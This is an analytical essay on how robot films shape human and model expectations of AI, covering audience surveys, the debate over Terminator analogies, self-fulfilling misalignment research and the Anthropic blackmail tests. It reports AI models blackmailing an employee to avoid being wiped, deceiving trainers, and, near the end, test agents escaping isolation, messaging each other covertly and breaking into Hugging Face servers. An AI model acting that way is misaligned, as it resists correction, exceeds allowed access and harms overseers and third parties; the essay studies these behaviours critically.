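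The students found bad futures much easier to describe. They described uprisings and machine dictatorships, and about a third of them named a film. One answered, "Like the Matrix!" Their good futures were either short and vague or very close to the present, with robots that wash the dishes and houses that respond to spoken commands. Hardly anyone mentioned a film for these. Vicsek and Pinter call the difference an imagination gap, and they worry that people who can't picture a good future with AI will find it hard to argue for one in politics.

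Paulie's robot fits these students' idea of a good future, though none of them is reported to have mentioned it. Horstmann and Krämer heard similar views when they interviewed 13 students before their survey. Twelve expected robots to help with housework, and six expected to use them for company or entertainment. But ten thought robots would not replace their social contacts, and most didn't want them to.

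Vicsek and Pinter conclude that films affect what people can imagine more than what they expect, and the interviews with the 60 students in Budapest support this well for that group. Only two of the students thought science fiction highly realistic, and six thought it entirely unrealistic. Students usually said that films take something true and exaggerate it terribly. Many put the worst outcomes 100 to 200 years away, so they could take the films half seriously without having to do anything. A few had reacted against the gloom and become more positive about AI.

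The interviews are less informative about how strong the influence is. Asking people for the worst possible future with robots is almost asking for the plot of a film, and they may name one only because it is a quick way to answer. The Americans in the survey by Banks answered a plainer question, what a robot is. The 25 keywords that ran through their answers included "tasks", "programmed", "assembly" and "vacuum", and none of them referred to violence or rebellion. Many of these people named the Terminator a few minutes later, so they knew of it but didn't need it to say what a robot was.

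Of the 13 students who spoke to Horstmann and Krämer, seven mentioned the fear that robots would rise against people, and nine referred to robot films. Yet 12 said at some point that they didn't expect robots to have a will of their own, which an uprising seems to require, at least as films usually tell it.

### How large the effect could be

In the two surveys with usable figures, what people remember of film robots accounts for at most 5 to 7 percent of the variation in what they think of real ones. Horstmann and Krämer put the strength of the link between remembered villains and fear of a robot uprising at 0.28, on a scale where 0 means no link and 1 would mean a very strong one. If this were an ordinary correlation and you picked two people at random, the one who remembered more villains would also be the more worried in about 59 cases out of 100, compared with 50 if there were no link.

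Menacing robot characters were associated with expecting a threat, and sympathetic ones with trust, so the number of robot films someone has seen shouldn't be used to measure how much fear they have absorbed. Watching science fiction in general doesn't make people hostile to technology in any simple way, and in some American surveys, people who watched more of it were more supportive of AI.

Even these small figures may overstate the effect of films, because people choose what they watch and because the survey questions themselves brought films to mind. They could also understate it, because someone's memory of characters is a poor record of a lifetime of viewing, and such errors usually make a real connection look weaker. Comparing individuals would also miss any effect that films have had on everyone. The experiments don't settle the matter, since the one with a full-length film gave a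 clear result for knowledge but an uncertain one for willingness to use a robot. An experiment that randomly assigned people to watch *The Terminator*, *Short Circuit* or a film without robots, and questioned them again some months later, would be more useful than another survey.

Such a study would also need to ask about language models specifically. Horstmann and Krämer asked about social robots, Banks showed people a humanoid, and Appel and colleagues asked about care for the elderly. A language model has no body, and many people use one every day for work or homework, so their opinion of it may have little to do with what they think of a walking robot. But people don't separate the two completely. When Banks asked for robot characters, some people named the voice assistants Alexa and Siri.

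The age of the data matters for the same reason. In the survey that Horstmann and Krämer published in 2019, 43 percent of people thought robots would never be more intelligent than humans. Only about 11 percent had ever met a social robot, so most had little besides films and news reports on which to base their views. The students whom Vicsek and Pinter interviewed in 2024 and 2025 had mostly used ChatGPT or something like it. They relied less on films than the earlier group and talked more about misinformation, jobs and unfair decisions by AI. These were different students, so some of the change may be chance, but it is what you would expect if experience with AI reduces the influence of films. Some students, though, took ChatGPT's fluency as a sign that the films might have been partly right.

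## The case for the Terminator comparison

Many people who hear a warning about AI already have *The Terminator* in mind, and those who give the warnings often wish they didn't. In a March 2021 episode of the podcast The Weeds, *An A.I. wrote this title*, the journalist Matthew Yglesias discussed the dangers of AI with Kelsey Piper, a staff writer at Vox. He played a clip from *Terminator 2* and asked whether that was for real. Piper didn't think the danger looked much like the films. She thought they had damaged work on it, because anyone who pictures armed robots that come to loathe humanity will find the idea ridiculous. She preferred to compare AI to the cigarette company Philip Morris.

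The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI and other dangers, had the same trouble. Emilia Javorsky, who works there, told Hilden in *How new science fiction could help us improve AI* that when the institute first talked about the risks of AI, every article about its work had a Terminator in it.

A year after the podcast, skluug (2022) argued in *AI risk is like Terminator; stop saying it's not* that Piper should have answered yes to Yglesias's question. The blogger, who claimed "zero relevant expertise", wrote that the time travel is nonsense but that Skynet is what people who worry about AI fear.

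### Two claims and a missing step

skluug's argument has two steps: we may eventually create AI more powerful than human beings, and that AI may not share our goals. skluug considered both claims obviously plausible, and thought this was why so many stories about rogue AI exist. That explanation of the stories is doubtful, since film-makers need villains whether or not AI is dangerous. But skluug wasn't offering the film as proof, so the two claims have to stand without it.

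Yudkowsky defended both claims in an interview with Sam Harris, a neuroscientist and podcaster. MIRI, as the Singularity Institute was later called, published the transcript as *Sam Harris and Eliezer Yudkowsky on “AI”* (2018). For the first claim, Yudkowsky compared people with chimpanzees. Chimpanzees may be better than us at drawing ants out of a nest with a stick, but that skill matters little to the world economy. He could imagine an AI so far ahead of people at nearly everything that we would contribute about as little to its economy as chimpanzees do to ours.

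People resist the second claim for a different reason. They expect a very intelligent being to want something worthwhile. Yudkowsky answered with the orthogonality thesis, which holds that a highly intelligent mind could have almost any goal. If a visitor from another dimension offered our civilisation a million dollars for every paperclip we made, we would get very good at making paperclips. We would look for better methods, and we would keep growing food so that we could carry on. If we could do all this without becoming stupid, a machine that wanted paperclips for their own sake needn't be stupid either.

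The example makes such a machine seem possible, but not likely. Harris mentioned the physicist David Deutsch, who thinks of future AIs as our descendants, with values that grow out of ours even where they differ. Yudkowsky replied that nobody can settle this by definition, because what a system does is an empirical question. He was right, but his own view can't be settled by definition either.

Both of skluug's claims could be true without anyone getting hurt. A neighbour can be much stronger than you and want quite different things, and still leave you alone. skluug thought the two claims were an adequate summary and treated the reason for the harm as an additional detail, but the best-known objection to the Terminator comparison is about that reason.

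### Hatred and indifference

Harris wanted to set aside what he called a "cartoon fear" that machines will spontaneously become malicious and send armies of robots to attack us. Yudkowsky said that people on all sides were annoyed with journalists who put a picture of the Terminator on every article. He added that nobody sensible thought computers would defy the laws of physics and acquire a wish to harm people for its own sake.

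He feared machines that would harm people as a means to something else. He summed up instrumental convergence with a remark by Stuart Russell, the textbook author, about a machine whose only goal is to fetch coffee: you can't bring the coffee if you're dead. Such a machine could also have a reason to deceive you, much as a conman deceives people to get their money even if he takes no pleasure in their false beliefs. Asterisk's *More Was Possible* repeats the best-known version of the idea: "The AI does not hate you, nor does it love you", but it can use your atoms for something else.

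skluug replied that the films contain no such hatred either. Reese says that Skynet saw all people as a threat, and in the sequel it attacks because its operators try to pull the plug. Neither account mentions loathing. skluug suspected that critics were thinking of *The Matrix*, in which one of the machines makes an impassioned speech describing humanity as a plague.

On this point skluug was right, and Piper had misremembered the film. So had her Vox colleague Dylan Matthews, whose article "AI disaster won't look like the Terminator. It'll be creepier." describes Skynet, according to skluug, as something people built on purpose to slaughter people. Matthews also discussed the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who expected some AI systems to seek influence. Matthews took this to mean persuading people, but Christiano had meant influence over resources of every kind, including control of the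 military, which is much closer to Skynet. In a reply under skluug's essay, a commenter who was evidently Matthews admitted to not having seen *The Terminator* in a while.

The films still fit instrumental convergence only loosely, because neither gives Skynet a goal that it needs to survive to achieve. Yglesias returned to the subject in 2022 in Slow Boring's *The case for Terminator analogies*, and supplied a goal by supposing that someone had told Skynet to eliminate threats. This would explain why it fights back and why it is willing to destroy the country it defends. But Yglesias added the instruction himself, and a viewer could just as easily conclude that Skynet wants to live for its own sake, which would not be instrumental convergence. Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, said on Harris's podcast, Making Sense, that an AI doesn't need a survival instinct to realise that it has to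 survive.

In *Terminator 2*, the danger also begins when Skynet becomes self-aware, but instrumental convergence doesn't require self-awareness. Someone who learned about the danger from the film might watch for signs of consciousness and feel safe if they saw none.

Skynet is also a poor schemer by Yudkowsky's standards, because it lets its operators find out what it has become while they can still try to stop it. He expected a capable AI to seem friendly, because people give more resources to a machine they believe is nice. Harris mentioned that the astrophysicist Neil deGrasse Tyson had said he would unplug a troublesome AI or shoot it. Yudkowsky thought Tyson should ask what he would do if he were the one in the box, with someone less intelligent pointing a gun at him; Tyson surely wouldn't start by making demands.

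Yudkowsky once tried to demonstrate this in online chats. He played an AI locked inside a computer, and the other player let it out, despite having been sure he could always refuse. A second sceptic, who had watched this happen and still thought nothing could persuade him, did the same. Yudkowsky has kept the conversations secret to make the point that you can't foresee what a cleverer opponent will try. But the secrecy also makes the games weak evidence, because nobody else can examine what persuaded the two men or judge whether a machine could do it.

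skluug conceded that the films leave most of this out. The war is a roughly fair fight, because there would be no film if people didn't stand a chance, and the machines never do anything particularly clever. If this was an objection, skluug thought, the real danger was "worse than Terminator". That only follows if AI becomes as capable as Yudkowsky expects.

### What fans of the films know

Yglesias had seen the first two films dozens of times. He wrote that most people saw them once twenty years ago or have watched some clips, and remember Arnold Schwarzenegger as a time-travelling android who gets into fights. The fights take up most of the screen time, but fans know that the part about AI happens offscreen, when Skynet starts a nuclear war. So if Yglesias tells a casual viewer that *The Terminator* is about catastrophic AI risk, the viewer may think he is afraid of a strong android in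 a leather jacket, and conclude that he is an idiot.

Some people who rejected the comparison were casual viewers themselves. One of skluug's readers had often repeated that Skynet was nothing like the real concern, then watched *Terminator 2* for the first time and was embarrassed to find that it wasn't far off.

If Yglesias is right about what people remember, anyone who uses the comparison has to correct it immediately. He wrote a sample conversation in which a stranger asks an AI safety researcher whether the work is about something like the Terminator. The researcher answers "Basically!" and at once rules out androids with shotguns. Other readers told skluug that the androids were the main problem, because they make people think the danger lies in robot bodies. skluug admitted to having overlooked this, but argued that no particular route to an AI takeover is very likely, and that robots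 at least give people something to picture, whereas "like Philip Morris" does not. A vivid picture may help get attention, but it is bad for judging risk, since people tend to overestimate the likelihood of whatever they can easily imagine.

The BBC quoted several researchers who thought that films like The Terminator created misplaced fears, including Edward Grefenstette of Facebook, who said an uncontrollable AI was "not going to happen". Yglesias took encouragement from this, arguing that if complacent researchers found the films annoying, worried ones should embrace them. But worried researchers found them annoying too, and we can't infer how the films affect audiences from either group's irritation.

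Yglesias also thought the series was right about the politics. Sarah Connor believes she can prevent the war by destroying one research programme, but *Terminator 3* shows she has only delayed it. He argued that armies won't stop developing AI while their rivals continue, and that an American ban would pass the lead to China. He concluded that someone has to solve the technical problem of making a safe AI.

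His evidence for this is how armies behave, which he could have described without the film. Someone who stopped watching after *Terminator 2* would have concluded that blowing up the laboratory works. A reader who replied at Slow Boring preferred an international treaty enforced by an institution in Switzerland, an idea taken from William Gibson's novels. Since there are stories to support either policy, the choice between them has to be based on something other than fiction.

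### Which audience matters

Yglesias wasn't sure that it mattered whether the general public understood the problem. skluug thought it might, and was encouraged by the example of asteroid preparedness. The philosopher Toby Ord had said in an interview that political support for it coincided with the films *Deep Impact* and *Armageddon*, which drew attention after people had seen a comet hit Jupiter on the news. This is a bit like what *WarGames* did for computer security. But nobody can tell how much of the support came from the films and how much from the real comet, and Ord wasn't optimistic about repeating the success with other risks.

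skluug had also argued that it was dishonest to deny a real resemblance just because it sounds crazy. A commenter called Mauricio disagreed. Busy people decide very quickly whether an idea deserves their attention, and many of the engineers who build AI and the officials who make policy were already sceptical. If you tell them the danger is like a film, they may stop listening, or suspect that you got the worry from the film in the first place. The danger resembles the film in some ways and differs in others, so Mauricio saw nothing false about emphasising the differences.

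skluug gave some ground in a follow-up post and called the remark about dishonesty too idealistic. The comparison might put off some audiences and attract others, skluug suggested. Mauricio roughly agreed, but thought that it put off the people who mattered more.

The disagreement is partly about who has to act. If AI companies can make their systems safe themselves, or with help from universities and non-profits, it would be foolish to alienate engineers. If the job needs public money on the scale of the Apollo programme, voters have to care about it, and skluug thought that one moment of real alarm might be worth more than ten reasonable points. But skluug noted that public interest in climate change came after scientists agreed about it, and that AI experts had reached no such agreement. Even skluug's plan may therefore require persuading engineers and researchers first.

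Neither side had measured anything. Mauricio relied on an impression of engineers and officials. On the other side, the reader who came late to *Terminator 2* recalled from his own conversations that the comparison usually made the danger feel more real to people, especially if he pointed out the differences straight away. Another commenter proposed testing the messages, which would be easy enough. You could give engineers and members of the public the same warning, mention the film in half the copies, and see who wanted to know more.

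The existing evidence helps only a little. In Young and Carpenter's survey, reminding Americans of robot films made no significant difference to their opinions overall, so skluug may have expected too much from *Terminator*. But the survey was about weapons, and it didn't measure whether people paid attention. Mauricio's worry has at least one good example. The cryptographer Matthew Green dismissed some of the people concerned about AI as having seen *Terminator* too many times.

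In 2025, people who worried about AI were still arguing over how to talk to the public. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, described moderates who thought a cautious message kept them on good terms with universities, companies and governments. MIRI thought the public was tired of careful messages and might respond to a blunt one. Alexander believed both sides were sincere, but noted that each also thought its own message was better publicity.

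### Yudkowsky's own story

In September 2025, Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and devoted one of its three parts to a story. In it, a company called Galvanic builds an AI called Sable, which wipes out humanity with an artificial cancer. The other chapters are full of parables. Relying on fiction was a surprising choice for Yudkowsky, who had written the 2007 essay against fictional evidence.

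Several critics disliked the fiction. Ball (2025), in *The end is nigh*, called it "third-rate sci-fi". He noticed that in one parable after another, sceptics scoff at a wiser character and then die horribly, an outcome the writer chose. He also complained that there was no account of how present AI would lead to one that could kill everyone, or of why safeguards would inevitably fail. A reviewer at Lawfare was more generous about the writing but considered the thesis unproven. The thesis depends on how hard it is to align AI with human goals, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what happens before anyone builds a superhuman one.

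The most detailed attack came from Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, published on the website of Mechanize, an AI company. They weren't neutral, since they began by saying that their critics think their work will destroy the world. In the chapter that contains the book's main argument for misalignment, they found about 800 words of dialogue between two aliens, more than 1,400 words about an invented AI called Mink, and effectively no experimental research.

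Yudkowsky and Soares list real cases in an online appendix to their book, including AI models that cheated on coding tasks and one that resorted to blackmail. Barnett and colleagues replied that these behaviours were humanlike, whereas the book predicts alien ones. This is a fair criticism of the theory, but a superhuman AI with ordinary human selfishness could be dangerous too.

*Resources for Part II*, on the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, explains why the book uses a story that "isn't a prediction". Yudkowsky and Soares think stories can be compelling in ways that dry reasoning can't, and they see value in imagining concretely how the future might go. They also warn that a path made of plausible choices soon becomes very unlikely as a whole, as Yudkowsky had argued years earlier. They are still confident about the outcome because they think many paths lead to it.

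This answers part of the charge of inconsistency. Yudkowsky had objected to people treating invented events as evidence, and he and Soares tell their readers not to. But he had also argued that a story can distort people's estimates even when they know it isn't true, and a disclaimer doesn't prevent this. Some of their other explanations describe choices he would have criticised in a film. According to If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, they chose the setup because it was "plausible and easy to write", and made Galvanic fairly careful so that Sable would have a challenge. In the book's *Why did you have Sable’s expansion phase go that way?*, they say they kept the pace slow partly because a faster story would have felt less plausible, although they think a real expansion could well be faster.

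A story can illustrate an argument without supporting it. The Sable story describes one way a program without a body could hurt people, which may help readers who can't picture that, but it is no more evidence that this will happen than *The Terminator* is. Its details don't matter much to the argument. AI in Context's *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* says that a retelling changed some of them for simplicity or to make Sable more like current AI.

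The same goes for the book's analogies. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine enslaving unfriendly dragons, and say it hardly matters how slowly the dragons grow up, because the adults will roast you anyway. This shows why they don't expect gradual progress in AI to save us. But as Barnett and colleagues point out, dragons don't exist, so we have no idea whether slow growth would give anyone time to make them safe.

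Barnett and colleagues also rely on an analogy. They say that suspecting a friendly AI of hiding murderous goals is like suspecting a colleague who brings cookies to the office of planning to poison everyone. We trust the colleague because we have long experience of colleagues, and the dispute is about whether AI deserves similar trust.

Yudkowsky had given Harris a better example of an outcome that is easier to predict than the path to it. AlphaGo plays the board game Go better than any person. The best human players can't predict its moves, or they would play as well as it does, but they can predict that it will win because they know what its makers built it to do and have watched it play. Nobody has a similar record for superhuman AI, so Yudkowsky and Soares need an argument for their ending that people can check without relying on the story. One of Barnett's readers defended purely logical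 arguments because some dangers may not appear until AI is very capable. That's reasonable, but somebody still has to show that the premises are true.

Miller (2025), in *Book Review*, opened with a parable because every chapter of the book does. By the time he reposted the review in his newsletter, Changing Lanes, an experiment had partly changed his mind, though not about the book's prose. AI models judged work positively about 74 percent of the time, but only 3 percent when told that positive judgements would lead to "punishment", although the work was identical. Miller concluded that the models were acting on the consequences they anticipated, which he considered a step towards having a goal.

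## Robot stories in the training data of language models

Some of the students in Budapest felt that *The Terminator* had influenced them although they had never seen it, and the film may influence language models in a similar way. The models' training data includes film scripts, plot summaries and decades of argument about Skynet, from which they learn, among other things, how people expect an AI to behave. Some researchers suspect that models may then behave that way themselves, so that stories about dangerous AI help to make AI dangerous. They call this self-fulfilling misalignment.

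Turner (2025), in *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI*, argued that training a model to predict a blog post about the bad goals of powerful AI makes the model more likely to adopt bad goals. The concern applies to researchers' warnings as well as films. Turner, who works at Google DeepMind, wanted AI companies to test the idea and act quickly if the evidence supported it. In Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem*, he called the idea "pretty hypothetical", though he thought the mechanism was probably real.

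### From a story to behaviour

A film can affect a model in this way only if the training text contains a pattern that the model can learn. For example, a model predicting the next line of a story in which engineers are about to unplug a computer will do better if it has learned that computers in stories tend to resist. But there are also stories about Wall-E and Johnny 5, and AIs were villains only about half the time in Stat Significant's count of films. If friendly machines balance hostile ones, the stories contain no general pattern of AI hostility for the model to learn.

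The model then has to apply the pattern to itself. Developers usually tell it, in instructions placed before the conversation, that it is an AI assistant, which makes whatever it has learned about AIs relevant. Models can make this connection. Transformer describes one that received extra training on sentences such as "The Pangolin chatbot answers in German" and "Latent AI makes Pangolin". When told that it was Latent's AI, it answered in German.

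The situation also has to resemble a story. A message saying that engineers will delete the AI tonight might lead the model to act like a film villain, but a request for a soup recipe wouldn't. Finally, the pattern has to survive the later training that developers use to make a model helpful and harmless. If that training covers the situation well, stories about machines like HAL should have little effect on what the model does.

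The clearest case of a model taking on a role from its training text involves a research paper rather than a film. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, had published transcripts of an experiment in which an AI deceived its trainers. Transformer reports that during the training of Claude 4, the model sometimes adopted the persona of that deceptive AI, probably because the transcripts were in its training data. Anthropic had to take extra measures to stop it.

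### Asking a model about Skynet's choices

Language models can retell robot stories, which shows that they have learned them. Sermanet, Majumdar and Sindhwani (2025) used this ability to build *SciFi-Benchmark*, a test of robot ethics. They asked a language model to list works in which a robot or AI makes a good or bad decision, and then to recall each decision, describe the situation and invent alternatives. They did not give it the scripts or books. The list included 824 films, series, novels and scientific books, with *Short Circuit* entered under "Johnny 5". The resulting test has 9,056 questions with 53,384 possible answers.

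The model's question about Skynet misstates the network's motive in the film, saying that it is about to launch a nuclear strike to preserve life on the planet. Sermanet and colleagues argue that such errors don't matter much, since an invented dilemma can be as good a test as one from an existing story.

Three people then judged 264 of the answers, covering 51 questions from six works: *2001*, *The Terminator*, *WALL-E*, *R.U.R.*, Asimov's story "Runaround" and Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. The main results use only the 189 answers on which all three agreed. The fictional machines' own decisions matched the human judgments 21.2 percent of the time. Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google language model, matched the human judgments 79.4 percent of the time when it had to label each answer as desirable or not.

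The 21.2 percent is probably 7 decisions out of 33, since each question has at most one decision from the original story. It describes what machines did in stories, while the second percentage measures how well a model can tell which actions people would approve of. Random labelling would score about 50 percent on the second measure. Skynet might also have scored well on it, if it understood what people wanted but didn't care.

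Sermanet and colleagues also had Gemini write rules that would have prevented the bad decisions in the stories. They combined the rules into lists, which they call constitutions, and asked Gemini whether each answer broke them. With the best constitutions, agreement with the human judges rose to 95.8 percent. But one of the lists that scored this well was Asimov's Three Laws as amended by Gemini, and the single rule "Do what is best for humanity" reached 91.0 percent. Some of the improvement may also come from the new question, because it is easier to say whether an action breaks a rule than whether it is desirable.

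The rules drawn from stories helped more when the researchers told Gemini to swap good and bad. Its agreement with people fell to 23.3 percent without rules, but was 92.3 percent with 128 rules that Gemini had amended ten times. Sermanet and colleagues suggest that specific rules hold up better because the model can apply them without deciding what is good. For example, a robot can check whether it has left a fenced area even if someone has told it that evil is good. But the list is over 300,000 characters long, which makes it hard to review.

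Sermanet and colleagues go too far when they say that their results challenge the orthogonality thesis. They argue that a machine with broad intelligence will understand what people mean, and so is unlikely to turn the world into paperclips. But the thesis is about a machine's goals, and their test measures its knowledge. A machine could know what is ethical and still have bad goals, just as an embezzler can pass an exam in business ethics. Its answers may also differ from its actions, since a model that labels blackmail as wrong may still use it when it has a goal, an email account and a deadline. Sermanet and colleagues acknowledge that deception and scheming could undermine good results like theirs.

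Their results count against the simplest version of self-fulfilling misalignment, in which a model trained on text about *The Terminator* automatically sides with Skynet. They provide less evidence about subtler versions, because a direct question about right and wrong is the sort of case that later training covers well.

### Changing the training text

Researchers have to change a model's training text to find out whether text about AI makes it misbehave. In an early experiment of this kind, Anthropic trained Claude on two sets of fake documents and found that documents about reward hacking (getting a high score by cheating) made a model more likely to do it. AI Futures Project, the group behind the AI disaster scenario *AI 2027*, considers this the clearest example of self-fulfilling misalignment. Such concentrated extra training might have a stronger effect than the same ideas spread thinly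 across the internet. A reply to Turner's essay made a similar distinction, saying that there was already evidence from extra training on documents and that the more interesting question was whether the effects stay strong when such text is scattered through a model's original training data.

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, trained language models from scratch to test how text about AI affects them. One model learned from ordinary internet text. For another, they removed nearly all text about AI by dropping about 9 percent of the documents. Others received the ordinary text plus documents, written by language models, in which AIs behave badly or well in dangerous situations. The added documents made up about 1 percent of the training text. The models had 6.9 billion parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts, and were far smaller than the leading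 commercial ones.

Tice and colleagues tested each model with 4,174 questions, each offering one good and one bad action. In one, an AI designing its successor can make the successor share its developers' goals or make it secretly loyal to the AI's own. The table gives the share of bad choices on the 2,671 questions that had matching documents. The last column shows the results after later training, with an instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless.

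| Training text | Bad choices before later training | Bad choices after later training |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 34% |
| Nearly all text about AI removed | 31% | 28% |
| Badly behaved AIs added throughout | 51% | 21% |
| Badly behaved AIs added only at the end | 74% | 43% |
| Well-behaved AIs added throughout | 9% | 9% |

A model that guessed would make the bad choice half the time, so on their own, the 45 and 51 percent results could come from models with hardly any tendency either way. The 74 percent result is harder to explain as guessing. The same model still made the bad choice 68 percent of the time on another 1,503 questions, for which nobody had written matching documents, compared with 40 percent for the model trained on ordinary text. The model with the higher rate had therefore learned something more general than the answers to particular questions.

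Surprisingly, the model that was trained on text about badly behaved AIs from the start behaved better after later training than the model trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier for later training to remove. But when they added the bad examples only at the end, the harm lasted. So the amount of bad text isn't enough to predict the result, and its timing may matter more.

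These results are good evidence that text about AI can change how a model answers, but weak evidence about the effect of films. The filter removed every document that mentioned "Skynet", "HAL 9000", "OpenAI" or "large language models". It also removed documents that combined a word like "robot" with one like "kills". Machine-learning terms were among the most common reasons for removal, so nobody can tell how much of the drop from 45 to 31 percent came from removing text about films.

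Tice and colleagues tested fiction separately, using friendly stories. In one set, a language model rewrote old novels to include a kind AI, giving Huckleberry Finn, for example, a cheerful and loyal AI companion. Stories like these worked much less well than short documents about AIs making difficult decisions, possibly because most of a novel describes other characters and the scenery. Hostile stories might be weak for the same reason, but the researchers didn't test them separately.

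Training a model cost about $35,000, so each version of the experiment also used only one, and some of the differences could be due to chance. The models were too limited to work as agents, so this experiment, like the one with Gemini, measured answers rather than actions.

### Anthropic's explanation for blackmail

Anthropic has applied the idea to its own models' behavior in a 2025 experiment, which gave AI models access to a fictional company's email. In one version, the model's goal was to serve American interests. The emails showed that an employee called Kyle was about to wipe the model and was having an affair. Some models threatened to expose the affair unless he called off the wipe. According to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, Claude Opus 4 used blackmail in up to 96 percent of runs.

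*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, May 2026) offers an explanation for Claude's behavior in the test. The later training meant to make Claude behave well had consisted almost entirely of conversations in which it didn't use tools to carry out tasks. According to the paper, when Claude had to act on its own, it fell back on what it had learned from its original training text. It treated the test as the beginning of a dramatic story and continued it as an AI in such a story would. The paper says Claude "most likely" learned these expectations from science fiction.

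The public heard a stronger claim. *Anthropic’s focus on hyperstition*, a critical post, quotes Anthropic's statement on social media that the source was "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation". (Hyperstition is the idea that writing about something helps bring it about.) A few days later, Euronews published a report by Leistner (2026), *Anthropic says ‘evil AI’ stories were responsible for Claude’s blackmail attempts*. Its headline omitted "most likely" and referred to stories rather than internet text, which also includes news reports and research papers.

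Kutasov and colleagues found that, in a test where an AI could sabotage cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more often when the instructions gave the AI a name other than Claude. This suggests that later training had tied good behaviour to the name Claude, and that without the name the model fell back on its ideas about AIs in general. The result doesn't show where those ideas came from.

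They also trained models on new stories about AIs that behave well, none specifically about blackmail, and these models misbehaved less. A larger collection, which combined stories with documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow, cut the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 percent. The critical post is right that this isn't evidence that evil AI stories caused the blackmail, because good examples can improve behaviour whatever made it bad.

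Anthropic also trained Claude on conversations in which people ask for advice about ethical dilemmas and Claude explains what it would do and why. This training included no stories about AI, yet it reduced the average rate of misbehaviour on three tests, including the one with blackmail, from 22 percent to 3 percent or less. That improvement does not show that Claude had resorted to blackmail because it had read too little advice.

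These methods are also hard to judge from the blackmail test alone. Every Claude model since Haiku 4.5, released in October 2025, has scored zero on it, but Anthropic had trained Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 on scenarios much like the test. Models may also recognise that they are being tested. In some evaluations described by Transformer, Sonnet 4.5 mentioned being tested more than 80 percent of the time, whereas Sonnet 4 had inferred it less than 10 percent of the time.

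Fictional AIs may be less interested in survival than Anthropic's statement suggests. When Sermanet and colleagues had a model label the reasons for bad decisions in 783 works, self-preservation accounted for only 5.1 percent, compared with 14.8 percent for misinterpreted instructions. The model's labels are rough, however. Famous films also appear more often in training text than obscure ones because people write about them more, and in two famous examples, HAL and the Skynet of *Terminator 2* turn on people who are trying to shut them down.

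### Other causes of the same behaviour

Claude could have learned to blackmail from rewards in later training. A model rewarded for finishing tasks whatever the obstacles may learn to treat an employee as an obstacle. Kutasov and colleagues rejected this explanation partly because misbehaviour fell slightly during a smaller version of later training. But that version focused on making the model harmless, so the result doesn't rule out that rewards for coding or other tasks had the opposite effect.

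Instrumental convergence could also explain the blackmail. In one example that Kutasov and colleagues quote, the model reasons that it needs to prevent its decommissioning because that would end its ability to serve American interests. A science fiction writer who read the Transformer article argued that AIs behave badly in both stories and reality because seeking power makes sense from the AI's point of view. On this view, the stories predicted the behaviour rather than causing it. But a model could have learned this reasoning from the essays that warn about it.

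A third possibility is that the test itself produced the result. It gave the model a goal, a threat and a secret it could use to remove the threat, and a model trained on thrillers could predict that blackmail comes next. Those thrillers needn't involve AI, since human characters often blackmail each other. If Claude was imitating an employee about to lose his job, removing *The Terminator* from its training text wouldn't prevent the behavior.

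Researchers could separate these explanations by changing one thing at a time. They could train one model without fiction about AI, another without stories about human blackmailers, and a third on everything, then give all three the same test. They could tell a model that it is a human employee facing dismissal and see whether it blackmails Kyle less often than when it is told it is an AI. Making the emails duller but keeping the same incentives should reduce the blackmail if the model is continuing a story, but make little difference if it is working out how to reach a goal. If rewards cause the blackmail, the rate should rise during the part of training that uses them.

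*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes recent models that sabotaged code, helped with fraud, mislabelled material and coached whistleblowers in experimental scenarios. Little of this resembles a famous robot film, which weakly suggests that stories about evil AI don't explain all misbehaviour. But researchers chose these scenarios, so the list doesn't show which kinds of misbehaviour are most common.

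Even if the stories have some influence now, it may not last. AI Futures Project's *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy* predicts that later training will increasingly determine what models value. It cites an estimate that the share of computing power spent on training models to reason would grow from 1–10 percent in 2025 to half in 2026, though the group acknowledges that influence may not grow in proportion. The group also has a stake in the answer, because its own scenario is the kind of story people worry about. But so far, the effects of earlier text have survived later training in experiments by both Tice and Kutasov, although Tice and colleagues used a simpler form of later training than the leading companies do.

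Developers can act before they know the cause. They could remove stories about hostile AI, label them as bad examples during training, or add more stories about AI that behaves well. None of these would require people to stop making films about killer robots. One organisation has received a $5,000 grant for the third approach. In the experiment by Tice and colleagues, adding good examples worked much better than removing text about AI, but it lowered average scores on tests of general ability by 2 to 4 percentage points.

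## What the film robots get wrong and right about today's AI systems

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. People soon compared the break-in to *The Terminator*. OpenAI and a team of outside investigators have published long accounts of what the agents did and wrote, so anyone can check that comparison against what happened.

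The agents were taking ExploitGym, a hacking test in which each agent has to break into a piece of software through a particular flaw and retrieve a hidden code called the "flag". According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company ran the test without some of its usual safeguards, but meant to keep the agents off the internet and apart from one another. The 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and some of those may have no solution. Agents that were stuck found ways to leave each other messages on a company server and to reach the internet. They went looking for help and got into Hugging Face's systems, where they ran their own code on dozens of servers and obtained a limited amount of private data.

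METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is by two staff members of METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, and one from Redwood Research. They spent six days at OpenAI and had more than 70,000 of the agents' messages and files, along with about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' reasoning, the text a model writes before it acts. This was far too much to read, so they had an OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, do much of the analysis. The model made mistakes, and because copies of it had joined the attack, the investigators couldn't rule out that it had misled them. The details are therefore less certain than the main events, where OpenAI's account matches theirs.

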